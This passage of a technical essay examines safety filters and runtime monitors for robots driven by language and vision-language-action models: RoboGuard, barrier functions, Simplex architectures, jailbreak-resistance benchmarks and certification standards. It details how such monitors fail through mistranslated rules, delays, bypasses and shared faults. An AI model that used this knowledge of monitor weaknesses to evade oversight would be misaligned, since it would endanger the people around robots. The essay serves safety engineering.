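On a real wheeled robot, the guard stopped all 35 deliberately written harmful requests, which had all succeeded without it, and allowed all ten safe tasks. Even if the trials were independent, zero failures in 35 would be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 8%, and ten safe tasks would be too few to rule out a guard that wrongly blocks one in five.

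The drop from 92.3% to 2.3% is strong evidence that a separate checker helps when the planner has already gone wrong, but much weaker evidence about accidents in ordinary work. The planner refused nearly all the plain harmful requests by itself, so those requests barely tested RoboGuard. None of the tests checked whether RoboGuard would detect a hazard in a harmless-sounding errand, such as clearing a desk that has a laptop and a full cup on it. Such a hazard may be harder to recognise than a request for violence.

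The checker is proven to enforce whatever formula it is given, so the remaining failures come from formulas that are missing or wrong. In some tests, the second model had to recognise that a hammer is a possible weapon as well as a tool. In the office building, unsafe plans got through in 4.3% of tests when this model reasoned step by step before writing the formula, and in 12.8% when it wrote the formula straight away. Making its output more random as well raised the figure to 25.7%.

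### From a sentence to a limit on motion

A formula about places cannot express how fast a cup may approach a laptop, and Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that their logic may not suit tasks where dynamics are critical. Barrier functions can handle such constraints. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to infer which conditions in a scene are unsafe and a barrier filter to keep the arm away from them.

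An invented example shows how the two parts fit together. Suppose a camera finds a full cup in the gripper and a laptop on the desk, and the language model returns the pair "cup, laptop" with the relation "not above". Software then draws a circle with a radius of 30 cm around the laptop's centre, which covers the laptop, the width of the cup and some room for splashes. The barrier function is

h = r − 0.30,

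where r is the horizontal distance in metres from the laptop's centre to the cup. Height does not appear, so the forbidden region is a column that reaches to the ceiling. With the arm's speed as the action and α = 2 per second, the cup may approach at no more than 2h. That is 0.4 m/s when the cup is 50 cm from the centre, 0.1 m/s at 35 cm, and zero at the edge of the column. The cup can still move freely round it. An ordinary collision filter would have let the cup pass straight over the screen.

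The knife needs a limit on direction instead. If b is the unit vector in the direction the blade points and p is the unit vector from the knife to the person, then h = −b·p is non-negative exactly when the blade does not point towards the person. The filter can then turn the knife gradually as the arm extends.

The proof covers the motion, provided that the arm follows its speed commands and the positions are right, but which constraints exist depends on the language model's judgement. If the model treats the cup as empty, the filter has no constraint about the laptop and the cup takes the shortest path. Ravichandran and colleagues also object that Brunke and colleagues' method cannot edit or reason about its constraints while the robot is operating, which matters if someone puts down a second laptop halfway through the task.

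### Safety inside the action model

A vision-language-action model may not produce a readable plan that a checker can examine. In that case, designers can put limits on its output, train it to avoid hazards, or have another model supervise it.

Limits on a robot's movement are the easiest safety rules to enforce. *Inspect Robots* (2026), a framework for testing language models that control robot arms, uses a guard that clips each command to the arms' operating range. Such a guard is simple enough to verify, but it doesn't check the consequences of a movement, so it would allow a slow, smooth one that puts a can of something flammable on a lit burner.

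Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash refused in tests to stab a baby doll, but put a can on a lit burner and a tool in a toaster, according to Mehr News' *روبات جدید گوگل آسیب نرساندن به کودکان را میآموزد*. Știrile ProTV's *Google își antrenează roboții cu inteligență artificială să nu rănească bebelușii* reports that Robocurve, a company that evaluates robots in physical trials, found that robots crossed its threshold for acceptable risk in 27% of tests, and in 88% when testers blurred the camera images. Blurred images don't affect a limit on joint angles, because it relies on sensors in the joints.

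Safety training is harder to assess. In their survey of robot manipulation, Kim and colleagues group safety measures by when they act: while the robot plans, while its policy generates an action, or while it moves. They find limited evidence for the second group, which includes safety training. They also caution against treating a higher success rate as evidence of safety, because a robot can do something dangerous while completing its task.

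Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5, from November 2026, reviews a robot's reasoning as the robot acts in order to avoid hazards. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that safe completion of tasks rose by 33% with obstacles nearby and by 43% with people nearby. These gains are relative, so a rise of 43% could take a robot from 40% to 57% or from 60% to 86%, and either would leave many attempts unsafe or unfinished. The measure also combines safety with completion, so part of the gain may come from robots finishing tasks more often.

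The ASIMOV benchmarks have meanwhile moved from judging sentences to supervising robots. ASIMOV-Agentic, which Parada introduced in July 2026, measures whether a reasoning model refuses unsafe tool calls, predicts whether a task is possible, and asks for human help when it is uncertain. The announcement gives no scores. ASIMOV-Jailbreak, released with Gemini Robotics 2.5, tests resistance to unsafe requests in disguise, and news reports of the results differ:

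| Report | Gemini Robotics ER 2 | With Gemini 4 Argon as supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| Infobae | 82% | 99.5% |
| UA.News, citing Ars Technica | 73.5% | 98.8% |

UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* reports 1,500 prompts in the test, while Infobae reports hundreds of orders, so they may describe different parts of it. Both report that failures fell by a factor of more than 20, which is impressive progress at refusing bad requests. A different test would be needed for hazards that a robot creates during an ordinary job, such as putting a can on a burner while tidying.

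Supervision can also trigger a stop. Parada reports that Gemini Robotics ER 2 can detect when someone comes too close and bring the robot to a safe stop. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* states that its models' feature for stopping near people is not a guaranteed safety-rated system. Delay is one reason for caution, because a stop that has to work every time needs a short, fixed path from the sensor to the brakes. UA.News notes that Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers, which delays its commands.

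### Authorising each action

Each of these methods covers only part of the way from an instruction to a movement. *Silent Failures in Physical AI* (Or, 2026) reviews eleven lines of research and finds that none supplies the whole boundary between a model's proposal and its execution. The paper, whose author runs the company STATE16, proposes treating every action the model suggests as a request for authorisation. The system can then authorise the action, modify it, block it, switch to a fallback or refer the request to a person. To be authorised, an action must pass separate checks on the meaning of the request, the reliability of the robot's information, physical feasibility, site rules, timing, the availability of a fallback and the existence of a record for later review.

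The check on information is the one that the other methods mostly lack. In Or's example, a warehouse robot has the instruction to move to a pallet and proposes driving at 1.2 m/s. It takes 0.25 s to react, brakes at 1.6 m/s² and must keep a margin of 0.2 m, so it needs

1.2 × 0.25 + 1.2²/(2 × 1.6) + 0.2 = 0.95 m.

A robot is told to fetch a pallet, but something blocks its view and it can rely on only 0.8 m of clear floor. A check of the instruction's meaning accepts it, because fetching a pallet is harmless. The motion controller also accepts the command if it treats an outdated map as correct. This is what Or calls a silent failure, in which every component keeps running normally while the robot drives on false information. An authorisation step that counts only the reliable 0.8 m would block the command or lower the speed to about 1.04 m/s.

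Or's scheme is a useful list of what to check, but it does not make any of the checks reliable. The stopping distance comes from a formula, but a model still has to judge whether an instruction is harmless, and recording that judgement as "yes" or "no" omits how uncertain it was.

### Hazards nobody listed

The best argument for giving a model rules in words is that they cover more hazards. An engineer who writes barrier functions for collisions, spills and hot surfaces has still not covered nut allergies. A model that can apply "do not harm people" to an unfamiliar kitchen covers hazards that no fixed list would contain. Sermanet and colleagues provide some evidence that written rules help beyond the situations they were drawn from, since constitutions they generated entirely from edited photographs also improved answers to questions based on hospital injury reports.

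The objection is that covering a hazard in this sense means only that the model may notice it. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, describes an early benchmark on which the most cautious of eight systems rejected only 10% of openly hazardous tasks. Current models are far better at refusing. The survey also describes a second benchmark, which scored perception, planning and execution separately and showed a more lasting problem. Many systems perceived a hazard but failed to plan safely. A model's correct statement of the rule is therefore poor evidence that the robot's next movement will follow it.

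The two arguments concern different hazards, so engineers do not have to choose between them. A language model's judgement adds risk and no benefit when engineers can write the requirement as a formula, as with a stopping distance, but even a fallible judgement is better than none when nobody can. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes an architecture based on this division. Language models serve as "constrained assistants" that help to describe the scene and draft specifications, and other software checks their output wherever correctness has a formal definition. Beneath them, a Simplex arrangement with a verified backup controller limits what the robot can physically do.

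The layers add protection only to the extent that they fail in different cases. Suppose a planner proposes something harmful in one task out of 100 and a guard misses 5% of harmful plans. If their errors are independent, one task in 2,000 ends in harm. But if both go wrong because the map omits a child behind the sofa, the guard catches none of those cases. RoboGuard's planner and its formula-writing model were both GPT-4o and used the same map, so they probably shared some blind spots. Using a different model for the guard would help with mistakes that come from sharing a model, but only better sensing would help when the map omits a child.

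### A wrong rule, perfectly enforced

If a language model can add constraints but never remove them, the verified limits on speed and distance stay in force whatever the model writes. However, a constraint based on a mistranslated rule can still make the robot less safe, not just reduce its performance.

Suppose a kitchen robot has the rule "never leave a lit stove unattended". The correct formula is G(stove_on ⇒ in_kitchen), which means that whenever the stove is on, the robot is in the kitchen. The language model reverses it and writes G(in_kitchen ⇒ stove_on), so that whenever the robot is in the kitchen, the stove must be on. The robot is in the kitchen, the stove is lit, and the checker works flawlessly:

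| Plan | Correct formula | Reversed formula |
|---|---|---|
| Turn off the stove, then leave | Allowed | Blocked |
| Leave with the stove on | Blocked | Allowed |
| Stay, with the stove on | Allowed | Allowed |

The reversed formula forbids the one plan that removes the danger, which is turning the stove off, and allows the plan the rule was meant to prevent. RoboGuard's theorem would still hold, and the log would show no violations. A less reliable checker would sometimes let the robot turn the stove off. The collision filter would not help either, because the danger does not involve a collision.

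The planner might well have been right. In one of Sermanet and colleagues' examples, a model with a constitution in its prompt identified the violation when a robot chef was about to leave a lit stove, and proposed turning the stove off first. A checker that always overrides the planner would discard that correct answer and enforce the wrong formula.

Zheng and colleagues list checks that a generated specification should pass before anyone relies on it. The reversed formula passes several of them. Its syntax is correct, its terms refer to real things, and a robot can satisfy it by never touching the stove. Comparing it with the original requirement on just the first two plans in the table would expose the error. Engineers could store a few such plans and the right answers with each rule, and reject any translation that gets one wrong. They could also verify a template such as "whenever x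 is on, stay near x" once, and let the model fill in only the x.

Both remedies need a rule that somebody wrote beforehand. When a model identifies a new hazard and writes its own constraint, there are no stored examples and perhaps no suitable template, so the independent checks are weakest where the model's judgement is most useful. Even then, if the planner proposes turning off the stove and the formula forbids it, at least one of them is wrong, and the authorisation step can refer the question to a person. The robot can wait for the answer beside the lit stove, which both versions of the rule allow.

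## What the guarantee assumes

Apart from the statistical ones, the guarantees described so far rest on the same argument. The robot starts in a safe state, the filter allows only actions that keep it in one, and so the harm never happens. The logic is sound, but engineers have to establish five premises separately:

1. The requirement covers the harm.
2. The model covers everything that the robot and others around it can do.
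3. The robot knows its state accurately enough.
4. The backup works from every state in the safe set.
5. The monitor decides in time, and nothing can bypass it.

### A requirement narrower than the harm

A filter enforces its formula even when the formula is wrong, as with the misprint that would let an office robot drive across an epoxy floor. A correct formula can also cover less than people expect. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a monitor that brakes a self-driving car for obstacles its neural network has missed. If a deer jumps into the road and the network misses it, the monitor brakes, but it releases the brakes once the network detects the deer, even if the car then hits the animal.

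This is deliberate, because hitting the deer may prevent a worse collision with another vehicle, and the monitor cannot compare the two. But the guarantee then covers only obstacles that the network misses, while a passenger might reasonably expect it to cover collisions in general.

The best way to choose a requirement is to start from real accidents. Bansal and colleagues surveyed fatal crashes of cars under automated control and found that missed obstacles were the most common fault, so they built their monitor to guard against them. This makes the requirement relevant, but it doesn't cover accidents with other causes.

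### Brakes at 80% of their strength

The car in the running example began braking 9.18 m from the wall at 4.2 m/s. The monitor had calculated h = 0.72 for that state, so the car should have stopped 36 cm short. Suppose its brakes are worn and deliver 0.8 m/s² instead of 1. The car then needs 4.2²/(2 × 0.8) = 11.0 m to stop, and it hits the wall at

√(4.2² − 2 × 0.8 × 9.18) = 1.7 m/s.

The monitor calculated correctly and the backup braked as hard as it could, but the model contained the wrong braking strength. Measuring the error during the stop would not have helped, because the crash was unavoidable from the first pass of acceleration. The error is also small at first. After a tenth of a second of braking, the car moves at 4.12 m/s instead of the 4.10 m/s the model predicts, a difference its sensors may not detect.

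A disturbance bound would have prevented it. If engineers allow for a braking loss of up to 0.2 m/s², the robust safe set consists of the states where 1.6d − v² ≥ 0. The car at 10 m and 4 m/s is exactly on the boundary, so the monitor rejects the first proposal to accelerate and the car brakes at once. It stops right at the wall with worn brakes and 2 m short of it with good brakes.

The bound makes the car slower even when its brakes are good. The last row of this table gives the time for a 40 m trip from standstill to standstill, if the car accelerates at 1 m/s² and then brakes at the assumed strength:

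| Braking strength assumed by the filter | 1 m/s² | 0.8 m/s² | 0.5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping distance from 4 m/s | 8 m | 10 m | 16 m |
| Highest safe speed 10 m from the wall | 4.5 m/s | 4.0 m/s | 3.2 m/s |
| Time for a 40 m trip | 12.6 s | 13.4 s | 15.5 s |

Allowing for the worn brakes lengthens the trip by only 6%. But if the brakes deteriorate further, to 0.7 m/s², the car hits the wall at 1.4 m/s when it starts braking 10 m away, even though it obeyed the bound. Engineers can choose a more cautious bound, which makes the trip longer still, or have the car test its brakes at the start of every shift and set the bound from the result.

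### Others who break the assumed rules

A model also has to assume limits on what other vehicles and people do. In *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, Slagel, White and colleagues prove the safety of a drone that follows another drone. They assume that the leader's speed always stays between a minimum and a maximum. If the follower gets too close, its backup slows it to the minimum speed and no further.

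Suppose the minimum speed is 5 m/s and the leader stops to hover. A follower 10 m behind, already slowed to 5 m/s by its backup, would reach the leader in two seconds. Allowing for a leader that stops instantly would require a larger gap. If the follower flies at 15 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², it needs a gap of 10 m to slow down behind a leader moving at 5 m/s, but 22.5 m to stop behind one that is hovering.

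In another of Slagel and colleagues' examples, two drones meet head-on, as they might between tall buildings. The backup moves one drone sideways until the other has passed. The model assumes the other drone flies only straight ahead, so the proof does not apply if both dodge to the same side.

A robot that had to stay safe whatever others did could not move at all. The best approach is to choose assumptions that others have a reason to respect, such as traffic rules, and to state them openly. Someone who breaks the rules can still cause a collision, but investigators can then establish which assumption failed.

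### A position that is slightly wrong

Filters calculate h from an estimated state. Suppose the car's distance reading may be wrong by up to 0.3 m and its speed reading by up to 0.1 m/s. If the readings are 10 m and 4 m/s, the worst possible state is 9.7 m and 4.1 m/s, where h is 2.59 instead of 4 and the margin is 1.3 m instead of 2 m. A filter that uses these worst values remains safe, because braking is the right response in every state the car could be in.

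Steering round an obstacle is harder. If the robot cannot tell whether it is slightly left or right of the obstacle's centre, it also cannot tell which way is best to turn. A filter that looks for one action that is safe from every position the robot might be in may make the robot hesitate in front of the obstacle.

The alternative is to evaluate the barrier inequality at the estimated state x̂ and make it stricter. *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020) introduced a condition of this kind, which requires

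dh/dt ≥ −αh(x̂) + a + b‖u‖,

where the filter calculates dh/dt at the estimated state, and a and b grow with the largest possible error. The term b‖u‖ is there because an error in the state also makes the effect of the action u uncertain. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, combined this condition with a simulated backup controller. They tested it on a simulated Segway whose sensor placed it 0.4 m behind its true position. With an ordinary filter, the Segway left the safe set after 3 s. With the stricter condition, it stayed inside.

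When errors are large, however, there may be no action that meets the stricter condition. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) proposes a compromise. Its filter uses the worst possible state to calculate how h would change without any action, but the estimated state to calculate the action's effect. This lets it commit to one side of an obstacle. The compromise does not guarantee safety by itself, but a quick calculation afterwards can certify many of the chosen actions. In a second version, a neural network replaces the worst-case calculation, which makes the filter faster and less cautious but removes the guarantee.

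They compared the filters on a simulated quadrotor with 12 state variables, in 1,000 flights per filter. These are some of the results at the larger of two reported error levels:

| Filter | Unsafe flights | Flights that ran out of time | Computation per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard barrier function | 17.7% | 0% | 0.5 ms |
| Estimated state with an adaptive safety term | 15.7% | 0% | 0.5 ms |
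| One action for every possible state | 0% | 2.0% | 45.3 ms |
| Rober and colleagues' compromise | 0% | 0% | 2.3 ms |
| Learned version | 0% | 0% | 0.6 ms |

They also tested the learned version on the four-legged Unitree Go2. The robot underestimated the distance it had walked by up to 18%, and the researchers also shifted its position estimate 15 cm sideways. With a standard filter, it entered the forbidden area around an obstacle in three of ten trials, and with the learned filter in none. Ten trials without a failure are consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 26%, so the simulations are the stronger evidence. The researchers had set the error bound to cover both the drift and the shift, so the trials did not test errors beyond that bound.

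### Obstacles missing from the state

An error bound on the positions of known obstacles does not help if the robot has not detected an obstacle. Bansal and colleagues list four fatal crashes with public investigation reports. In three, the automated system did not detect a truck, a white semi-trailer or a crash barrier in the car's path. In the fourth, it kept changing its classification of a pedestrian and eventually ignored the pedestrian.

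Perception Simplex adds a second, simpler obstacle detector. It uses lidar, a laser scanner that measures distances in many directions. For each vertical column of laser points, it calculates the slope from one point to the next. Where the slope changes by more than 10 degrees, it counts the point as part of an obstacle. It does not need to distinguish a lorry from a pedestrian, because the car must avoid both. If the neural network has missed an obstacle that the car could hit, the monitor brakes.

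Because the detector uses only geometry, Bansal and colleagues could derive which obstacles it is guaranteed to detect. At distance x, it detects any obstacle at least kx + b tall, where k and b depend on the sensor. The guarantee assumes that the air is clear, the obstacle is wide enough for a laser beam to hit it, and at least one beam hits the ground in front of it.

The researchers ran the detector on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public driving data. Of 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision, it detected 7,402 by the automatic criteria. The researchers examined the other 163 by hand and found no true misses. In 153 cases the label was larger than the real object, and in ten the detector had split one vehicle into two. This is good evidence that the geometry works on real roads, though the count includes the same vehicles in successive frames, so there were far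 fewer than 7,565 independent tests.

The premise fails in bad weather because the lidar's range shrinks. By the researchers' rule of thumb, haze cuts the range to a tenth and dense fog to a hundredth, so a range of 100 m would fall to 10 m in haze and 1 m in dense fog. The lidar in their simulations needs a range of at least 3.9 m, the distance at which its lowest beam hits the ground. The method therefore could not work in dense fog. The car must recognise bad weather and slow down, or not drive.

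### Speeds at which the backup fails

Perception Simplex's only backup is braking. In Bansal and colleagues' simulations, the detector was guaranteed to find an obstacle as tall as the back of a saloon car from about 21 m away. Braking at 7.5 m/s², the car could stop in time from 17.71 m/s (64 km/h).

The car was tested in 2,400 simulations with starting speeds from 5 to 40 m/s. In a third of them, the neural network was made to miss a vehicle ahead. Below the limit, the car did as well as an ideal car that braked from the first moment. Above it, the car crashed more often than the ideal one because the detector sometimes found the obstacle too late.

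The remedy is to make the speed limit part of the safe set. The monitor must then prevent the car from exceeding 17.71 m/s even on an empty road. This rules out most motorway driving, since a car at 30 m/s would need guaranteed detection from about 60 m. A better lidar would raise the limit.

However, the tests did not come close to the boundary. Starting speeds rose in steps of 5 m/s, so the fastest one below the limit was 15 m/s, from which the car needs only about 15 m to stop.

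### A monitor that is late or bypassed

A correct decision that arrives late can be as bad as a wrong one. Suppose the monitor in the running example misses one check after the second acceleration, and the motors repeat the last approved command. The car then accelerates a third time and hits the wall.

Bansal and colleagues calculated a speed limit of 17.71 m/s for Perception Simplex, assuming a worst-case delay of 10 milliseconds. But their own timing measurements give a worst case of 38 milliseconds for detecting obstacles and another 10 for deciding what to do. If both occur together, their formula gives a limit of 17.4 m/s. With that delay, a car driving at 17.71 m/s could still be moving at almost 3 m/s when it reached an obstacle detected only at the guaranteed distance.

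The best protection is a stored backup command that the motors carry out when no new approval arrives in time, as in Black-Box Simplex. The stored command must not depend on the monitor's computer, because a crash there would then disable both the monitor and the backup.

The proof covers only commands that pass through the filter, so a maintenance program that sends commands straight to the motors would bypass the guarantee even without an attacker. Engineers can prevent this by giving the motors a single source of commands and letting only the monitor select it. Some bypasses are intentional, like the switch that lets F-16 pilots turn off Auto GCAS.

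### False alarms and missed detections

A more sensitive monitor misses fewer dangers but raises more false alarms. Suppose a monitor checks the road ten times a second and raises a false alarm in one check out of 100,000. The car then makes a needless emergency stop about once every three hours. If its neural network misses a dangerous obstacle once in 1,000 hours, the car makes about 360 needless stops for every useful one.

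Needless stops can also be dangerous, because a car that brakes hard on an open road may be hit from behind.

Requiring three alarms in a row would remove most brief false alarms, but would delay braking by 0.2 s. That delay would lower the safe speed of the simulated car in the Perception Simplex tests from 17.7 to 16.3 m/s. The requirement would not help with persistent false alarms, such as those caused by steam rising from a manhole.

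More information about the scene can reduce false alarms without delaying the response to real hazards. Perception Simplex locates obstacles but not lanes, so it may brake for a vehicle parked in the next lane. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) lets the safety layer use the neural network's lane estimates. The car brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, releases the accelerator for one in a neighbouring lane and ignores anything further away.

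They tested this in a driving simulator, with ten runs for each design and scenario. The researchers made the neural network miss every obstacle:

| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane: collisions | Obstacle near the car's lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The near-lane scenario measures nuisance, not safety, because the neural network alone also passed the obstacle without a collision. The improvement from one to seven on this measure is convincing even with so few runs.

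When the obstacle was in the car's lane, both safe designs stopped and never reached the goal. Synergistic Simplex therefore has a second link, which sends the violated constraint back to the planner and requests a new plan. The safety layer brakes only if the new plan is also unsafe. The driving software in the first simulator could not accept constraints, so the researchers tested this link in another simulator, where the car completed 29 of 39 runs. The car succeeded when the planner changed lanes before it reached the braking zone. The link therefore helps only if the planner can use the constraint and receives it early enough to plan around the obstacle.

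### Causes that disable both layers

Using the neural network's output in the safety layer means that a single fault might disable both. Bansal and colleagues analyse this risk with a graph whose arrows show how faults spread from one function to another. They allow the safety layer to use a function only if no path of arrows connects it to the obstacle detector that the safety layer is checking. Lane detection meets this condition. A program that prepares images for the obstacle detector does not, because an error there could make the network miss an obstacle and the safety layer fail to detect the miss.

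The condition only protects against faults confined to obstacle detection. If lane detection fails as well, Synergistic Simplex is riskier than its predecessor, Perception Simplex. If both functions fail and a fault has a 50% chance of spreading along each arrow, the chance of a dangerous command is 75% without a safety layer, 62.5% with Synergistic Simplex and 50% with Perception Simplex.

How much this matters depends on how often the two functions fail together, which the graph condition does not determine. Two functions can share a source of error even if there is no path between them. In the experiments, the lane and obstacle estimates came from the same network and the same sensors, so low sun or a dirty lens could cause errors in both. The proof avoids the problem by assuming that the sensors work, and the tests assume correct lane detection.

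Shared hardware is a simpler common cause of failure. The worn brakes in the running example weaken both the primary controller and the backup, and a flat battery can stop both. Separate sensors, computers and power supplies remove some of these causes. Where the layers have to share a part, as with brakes, engineers need a large enough disturbance bound, regular tests or a duplicate part.

### Checking the proof by machine

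Engineers can also make mistakes in the safety proof itself. NASA researchers have therefore written a general proof for runtime assurance in PVS, a proof assistant, which is software that accepts a proof only if every step follows from its rules. *A Formal Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance*, by Slagel, White and colleagues, uses essentially the same argument as the Simplex induction. Engineers then have to prove only that their own robot starts in a suitable state, that it stays safe between checks and the backup can take over whenever a check fails, and that the backup then keeps it safe. The unverified primary controller can remain a black box. In the paper's example, a car accelerates from rest towards a wall, and the proof requires only an upper limit on the acceleration that this controller can request.

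While working on this example, the researchers also discovered a missing requirement, a limit on the time between checks. They could not complete the proof without it because the car keeps moving between checks. They found a similar limit for the drone that follows another.

Their other paper extends the theorem to systems that hand control back to the primary controller. The extension also requires a proof that the monitor's test succeeds whenever this handover happens.

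A machine-checked proof almost eliminates logical errors, but it applies only to a mathematical model of the robot. Engineers therefore need other evidence that the software follows the model and that the real brakes are as strong as the modelled ones.

### What certifiers accept

Aviation authorities traditionally expect manufacturers to show, before an aircraft flies, that they developed each piece of software rigorously. In 2021, the international standards organisation ASTM published *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21), written mainly for drones. It describes runtime assurance as an alternative for functions that cannot meet the authorities' expectation, such as those that use machine learning.

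The standard turns several of the five premises into duties for the designer:

- Calculate where the monitor can detect trouble and where a backup can recover from it, and operate only where both are true. If the backup works everywhere but the monitor's terrain map covers only land, the drone must not fly over the sea.
- Measure every delay, from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery.
- Give the backup only data that has passed checks for range and consistency.
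- Detect and handle failures of the monitor, the switch and the backup themselves.

It also recommends defining an acceptable rate of false alarms, preventing rapid switching between controllers, and not using runtime assurance to make up for a badly designed primary controller. It sets no general figure for the false-alarm rate or the delay, because these depend on the aircraft and its mission. Runtime assurance also lets manufacturers update the primary controller after certification with fewer changes to the approval.

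Following the standard does not by itself secure approval. When ASTM wrote it, there was no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial drones with such functions. ASTM still lists the 2021 edition as active, and it appears in the Japanese Standards Association's list of ASTM standards for 2026.

Manufacturers of ground robots use general standards for safety-related controls, including IEC 61508 and ISO 13849. IEC 61508 defines four safety integrity levels. For a function that operates continuously, level 3 requires fewer than one dangerous failure in ten million hours. Demonstrating that rate by testing alone would take about 30 million hours without a failure, so certifiers also examine the design and the development process. A small monitor is therefore easier to certify than a large neural network. But a high integrity level for the electronics does not show that the safe set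 is correct.

Humanoids need additional rules because cutting the power can make them fall. ISO 25785-1 is meant for robots that must balance actively, and the chip maker NVIDIA reported in June 2026 that it was contributing to that standard. NVIDIA also described ISO/IEC TS 22440, on functional safety and AI, as an emerging standard.

The EU's Machinery Regulation will replace the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027, according to a Northern Ireland Assembly document. IBF Solutions, a consultancy, points to a clause on control systems that operate with some autonomy and whose behaviour evolves by itself. A fixed filter around a policy that keeps learning would be a natural way to address it. IBF Solutions also reports that industry representatives asked for a postponement because many supporting standards would be late. The Assembly document, which discusses a 2026 amendment, still gives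 the January date.

That amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). It delays until 2 August 2028 the AI Act's rules for high-risk AI built into products, as the Council of the EU's *Timeline simplification omnibus packages* shows. For machines, a further legal act is to add the corresponding technical requirements to the Machinery Regulation.

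At the end of July, there were still no harmonised standards for AI under the Machinery Regulation. A product that meets such standards is legally presumed to comply with the regulation. EUROGIP stresses that the regulation's essential health and safety requirements apply in full even without them. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises manufacturers to base their risk assessments on current technical standards in the meantime, and to consider the state of science and technology to avoid liability. A manufacturer that relies on a safety filter therefore has to justify the filter's assumptions case by case.

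### NVIDIA's Halos for Robotics

NVIDIA launched Halos for Robotics, a set of hardware and software for building safety functions into robots, in June 2026. All the details here are the company's own claims. Its IGX Thor computer runs the robot's AI and contains a "safety island", a separate processor with its own power, clocks and connections, which NVIDIA describes as capable of safety integrity level 3. One version of the operating system runs the AI under Linux and the safety functions under QNX, a real-time system, with a layer of software that isolates them from each other.

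Nesti and colleagues built this arrangement for a small rover, and it is now offered as an industrial product. It mainly supports the premise about the monitor. Another component adds cameras around the workplace, which could help a robot that cannot see behind a shelf. But those cameras also rely on AI perception, so engineers still need evidence of how often it misses a person.

NVIDIA reports more than 22,000 built-in safety mechanisms and assessments by two German testing organisations, TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland. The number of mechanisms is weak evidence about accidents because it does not show which faults they catch. The assessments are more useful, but they cover only the platform, so a robot maker still has to choose the requirement, calculate the safe set and verify a backup for its own machine. Agility, which makes the humanoid Digit, is adding the platform to its system for detecting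 people. At the launch, the operating system was available for early access, and NVIDIA said its robotics middleware was not yet suitable for safety applications.
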